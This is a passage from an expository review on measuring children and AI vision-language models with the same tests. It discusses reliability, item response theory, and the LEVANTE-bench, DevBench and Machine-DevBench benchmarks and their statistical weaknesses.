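2. Try out the procedure on a few people of each age and a few machines. Check that they can respond in the required way, and that the test is neither too easy nor too hard.
3. Estimate reliability by retesting people and retraining the machine with new seeds.
4. Correlate the scores with other measures, separately in people and in machines.
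5. Check whether the same items are hard for both.

More items can fix a problem at step 3. If 10 items have a reliability of 0.30, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.60 for 35 items of the same kind. Other faults need different repairs:

| Fault | Effect of more items of the same kind | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Slips and lucky guesses | They average out | More items |
| A shortcut that works on every item | The wrong score becomes more precise | New items |
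| Nearly everyone passes or fails | Little gain | Harder or easier items |
| A child has a bad day | Little gain | Another session |
| The machine misreads the prompt | None | Another task interface |
| Children's results exist only for other items | None | Testing children on the new items |

The Learning Variability Network Exchange (LEVANTE), an international project that studies how children differ in learning, has set numerical targets for some of these steps. LEVANTE's *Pilot psychometric goals* requires a test-retest reliability above 0.60 over a week to a month. Raw scores should correlate with age at 0.3 or more, and ability estimates from groups of tasks should correlate with school grades or standardised tests at more than 0.6. It sets no cutoff for measurement invariance, because different degrees of invariance limit the conclusions in different ways.

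A threshold of 0.60 makes sense for a project that compares individual children. It would rule out most of the infant speech tests described earlier, even those that work well for group averages. The age threshold is a weak check of validity. Almost every ability improves between the ages of 5 and 12, so a vocabulary test that really measured reading would still pass.

### Conflicts between the criteria

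Improving a test on one criterion can make it worse on another. *Creation and validation of the LEVANTE core tasks* describes nine tasks for children aged 5 to 12, all of them forced choice. Children can take them on a tablet or computer, with or without an experimenter in the room, and a program can score them. But choosing an answer is easier than producing one. A child may find the picture of a swordfish among four pictures by ruling out the other three, without being able to name or describe a swordfish.

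Guessing also narrows the range of scores. A child who knows 10 of 20 answers and guesses the rest averages 15 with two options per question and 12.5 with four. Using one format throughout creates the shared-format problem that Desai and colleagues found in AI benchmarks.

Pictures create a conflict between validity in machines and comparability with children. If researchers keep the drawings from a children's test, a model trained on photographs may fail because of the drawing style. If they replace the drawings, they lose the test's norms, as happened with BabyVLM-V2. They can solve this by giving the old and new items to the same children and estimating the difficulty of both on one scale, but that requires a new study.

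Longer tests are generally more reliable but harder to administer. LEVANTE's *Measure selection* allows 60 minutes of direct testing per child to cover language, mathematics, reasoning, executive function, social cognition and spatial cognition. It also notes that older children get bored with items meant for younger ones. LEVANTE's solution is adaptive testing, which the NIH Baby Toolbox uses to choose vocabulary items that suit each child.

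This saves time because an item is most informative when the child has an even chance of getting it right. In the simplest model of item response theory, the information from one item is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer, and the error variance of the ability estimate is about 1 divided by the total information. If children's true abilities have a variance of 1, then for 20 items:

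| Chance of a correct answer | Total information | Error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.00 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.49 |

The figures ignore guessing, which would lower both reliabilities. *The MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventories* reports that shortening worked in practice for vocabulary checklists that parents fill in. The full forms list hundreds of words, but adaptive versions with 20 to 25 words recovered children's abilities very well. In a validation study with more than 200 children, scores on the adaptive and full forms correlated at 0.92.

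Adaptive testing works only if researchers know how hard each item is, which means testing many children first. These data also help improve the item set. *oREV*, a paper on a picture vocabulary test for ages 3 to 8, explains that item response theory can identify items that are redundant or biased against a subgroup. Adaptive testing offers little to infant research, where sessions are short and a single look provides almost no information about ability.

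### LEVANTE-bench

The most thorough attempt so far to build a shared benchmark on such tests is LEVANTE-bench. Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026), in *LEVANTE-bench*, compared 22 models that process images and text with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12. Of these children, 1,020 took the tests at school in Colombia, 339 at home in Germany and 188 in a laboratory in Canada. They gave 309,108 answers in six tasks:

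| Task | What the test-taker chooses | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The answer to a problem | 4 |
| Matrix reasoning | The missing picture in a 3 × 3 pattern | 4 |
| Theory of mind | What a character in a story believes or feels | 2 to 4 |
| Mental rotation | The rotated copy of a shape, not its mirror image | 2 |
| Sentence understanding | The picture that fits a sentence | 4 |
| Vocabulary | The picture that fits a word | 4 |

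The need for a common format narrowed the mathematics test, because the researchers left out number-line items, which were not multiple choice.

Each model answered every item at least ten times in the main English evaluation, with the options in a different order each time. The order matters because a model could appear to do slightly better than guessing by always favouring one position. In preliminary tests of mental rotation, three models trained specially for spatial reasoning all scored exactly 59.0%, which a model could get this way.

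The preliminary tests also compared ways of wording the prompt, sometimes with large effects on accuracy:

| Task and model | Basic prompt | Best prompt | Worst prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary, Qwen 0.8B | 71.8% | 84.1% | 48.2% |
| Mathematics, Qwen 0.8B | 29.6% | 57.0% | 27.9% |
| Matrix reasoning, InternVL 2B | 38.0% | 41.8% | 17.7% |
| Matrix reasoning, InternVL 8B | 44.3% | 57.0% | 44.3% |

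The smaller Qwen model got its best mathematics score and its worst vocabulary score when told to reason step by step. Telling the InternVL models that they were experts raised the larger one's matrix reasoning score and lowered the smaller one's. In a separate comparison, the researchers tried eight prompts on five models and all six tasks, and looked for the prompt with the highest minimum score across the models on each task. A minimal prompt did best by this measure on four tasks, and they used it throughout. Using one prompt treats the models alike, but leaves the effect of wording out of the main results.

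Tan and colleagues then compared models with children in three ways.

**Task difficulty.** The researchers correlated each model's accuracy on the six tasks with the children's. Adaptive testing had given the children different items, so they used item response theory to estimate how every child would have done on every item. They used the split-half correlation between random groups of children as a ceiling. Larger and more accurate models resembled the children more, but even the commercial models were significantly below the ceiling, mainly because they were very good at vocabulary and very bad at mental rotation.

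This ceiling applies to group averages, so a model below it may still resemble some individual children. Six tasks are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. If they were a random sample of abilities, an observed correlation of 0.60 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.41 to 0.95.

**Item difficulty.** Within each task, the researchers correlated the share of runs in which a model got an item right with how easy the item was for children. The correlations were mostly positive but small. Multiplication and fractions were relatively hard for children, while the models had most trouble counting objects in pictures. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every mathematics item in this comparison right, so their correlations could not be calculated for that subject. The study gives no human ceiling at the item level, so it is unclear how much noise weakened the correlations.

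**Errors.** Two test-takers can fail the same item by choosing different wrong answers. To compare these choices, the researchers grouped children by ability and calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence for each item:

D = Σ dᵢ ln(dᵢ / mᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the share of children who choose option i, and mᵢ is the share of the model's runs that do. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and grows as the difference between them increases. In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, larger models best matched more able children, and the smallest models best matched less able ones. In vocabulary and matrix reasoning, the match depended more on the particular model.

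The formula has a weakness when a model never chooses an option that some children choose, because it then divides by zero. The researchers avoided this by adding 10⁻¹² to every share, but such a tiny number still produces a huge penalty. Suppose 85% of children choose the right answer and 5% choose each of the three wrong ones. The divergences for two invented models are:

| Model | Adding 10⁻¹² | Adding 0.01 |
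|---|---|---|
| Always right | 3.56 | 0.13 |
| Guesses at random | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The guessing model looks more like the children with the smaller constant, but the accurate model does with the larger one. Using only ten runs makes the problem worse, since a model that chooses an option 5% of the time has a 60% chance of never choosing it in ten attempts. Some of the resemblance between small models and less able children may come from this penalty, because models that spread their errors widely avoid it. More runs and a larger constant would show how much of the pattern remains.

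On mental rotation, all the models, including the commercial ones, performed at about chance level, and no prompt reliably changed this. Specialised vision networks can solve such problems, so not all neural networks share this failure. The models diverged little from children on this task, but that is poor evidence of similarity when a model is guessing between two options.

LEVANTE-bench does best on administrability. Children and models see the same pictures and choose from the same options, although some models also had to give a reason and the smallest had to answer with a single letter. It includes no adults and no children under five, so it does not cover the ages Dupoux was most interested in.

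Its validity is better supported for children than for models. The tasks come from a battery that researchers had assessed in children, but children and models differ in which kinds of item are hard for them, which suggests that some items work differently in models. Language also complicates the comparison, because the main results come from English prompts, while two-thirds of the children lived in Colombia and presumably took the tests in Spanish. Models scored similarly overall on translated versions, though many did worse on vocabulary.

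For reliability, the children's averages come from a large sample and the models' answers from repeated runs. Nobody retrained the models, so the results describe 22 particular models and don't measure how much performance varies across training seeds. Tan and colleagues also had no access to models of this type trained on children's experience, or to saved copies from earlier stages of training. The benchmark can therefore show which finished models resemble children of a given ability, but not yet whether any of them learns as children do.

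### DevBench and Machine-DevBench

An earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers covers younger children. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DevBench*, collected seven language and picture tasks with human answers to individual items, from infants of four months to adults. They calculated how far each model's pattern of answers was from people's, and how far two random halves of the human sample were from each other. They also tested an untrained network. On five tasks, a lower number means a closer match:

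| Task | Human halves | Best trained model | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the named picture | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.087 |
| Choosing a picture for a word | 0.091 | 0.179 | 0.740 |
| Choosing a picture for a sentence | 0.028 | 0.576 | 0.908 |
| Matching pictures to captions with different word order | not available | 0.250 | 0.258 |
| Word associations | not available | 0.495 | 0.495 |

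On the other two tasks, the measure is a correlation, so a higher number means a closer match:

| Task | Human halves | Best trained model | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants' looking at pairs of objects | 0.251 | 0.138 | 0.246 |
| Adults' judgments of similarity | not available | 0.397 | 0.054 |

The best model on the first task could score above the split-half human figures because the researchers did not correct those figures for splitting the sample. The untrained network did about as well as the trained models on word order and word associations, and better than all of them on infants' looking. So these three tasks, at least with this scoring, cannot show that training made a model more like people.

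Of the trained models, CVCL, which learned from a camera worn by a child, best matched infants' looking, and Tan and colleagues suggest that it represents pictures more as infants do. The evidence for this is weak, because an untrained network scored almost twice as high and the data come from only 73 infants. The word-picture task gives clearer results, with answers from 1,780 people aged three and over. On that task, less accurate models matched younger children better, and one model resembled younger people early in its training and older people later.

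*EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) argues that DevBench is too small and uses the wrong words for models trained on little data. The looking task has 75 trials with only 28 different words. On the word-picture task, 21% of the words never occur in BabyView, a collection of videos from cameras worn by young children. A model trained on those videos would fail such items because the words were missing from its training data, even if it learned well from the videos.

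Their replacement, Machine-DevBench, builds its items from the training text:

1. A program counts the words and groups them by frequency, from words that occur once to those that occur more than 512 times.
2. It keeps words that a picture can show.
3. A language model writes contrasting descriptions, such as "The dog is chasing the cat" and "The cat is chasing the dog", using only words from the training text.
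4. An image generator makes the pictures, in photographic and cartoon styles.
5. Other models remove items whose pictures do not fit.

The version that Lin and colleagues used contains only words shared by four training collections, so models trained on different collections can take the same test. It has about 3,700 trials. For a guessing model, the standard error falls from 5.8 percentage points on DevBench's 75 looking trials to 1.2 points on the 1,792 noun trials. The gain is smaller for grammar, which the benchmark splits into eight tasks. The negation task has only 74 trials.

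The researchers also trained each of their own models with three seeds. Guessing gives 50% on the test. One type of model trained on BabyView averaged 53.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across seeds, and another averaged 50.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.4. Even three seeds make it unlikely that one unlucky training run explains the results. The same two types scored 66.5% and 61.9% after training on pictures with accurate captions, so the test can detect learning.

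The drawback of Machine-DevBench is that it includes no answers from children or adults. Its main score is accuracy, and the most accurate model may not be the best model of a child. Restricting the test to words in the training text also hides vocabulary differences that come from hearing fewer words, which are part of what a model of development should explain.

Automatic filtering may also favour some machines. A word item stayed in the test only if a model called Perception Encoder rated the right picture above the others, and a version of that model later scored 98.7% on the word tasks, the highest score of all. People might find some rejected items clear or some accepted pictures confusing.

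Lin and colleagues report that scores on the old and new benchmarks correlate strongly across 16 of their models, both for accuracy and for similarity to people. But the 16 include models trained on deliberately mismatched captions, and some of these models learned nothing. Almost any two language tests would correlate across models with such a wide range of ability. The result supports using Machine-DevBench to test whether a model has learned words and grammar, but it does not show that the same items are hard for the model as for children.

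To find that out, researchers would have to give the new items to children. Collecting 100 answers per item would give each item a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. If each child answered 40 items, norms for all 3,700 items would then require 9,250 children. Norms for a sample of 200 items would require 500 children, about a third as many as took part in LEVANTE-bench.
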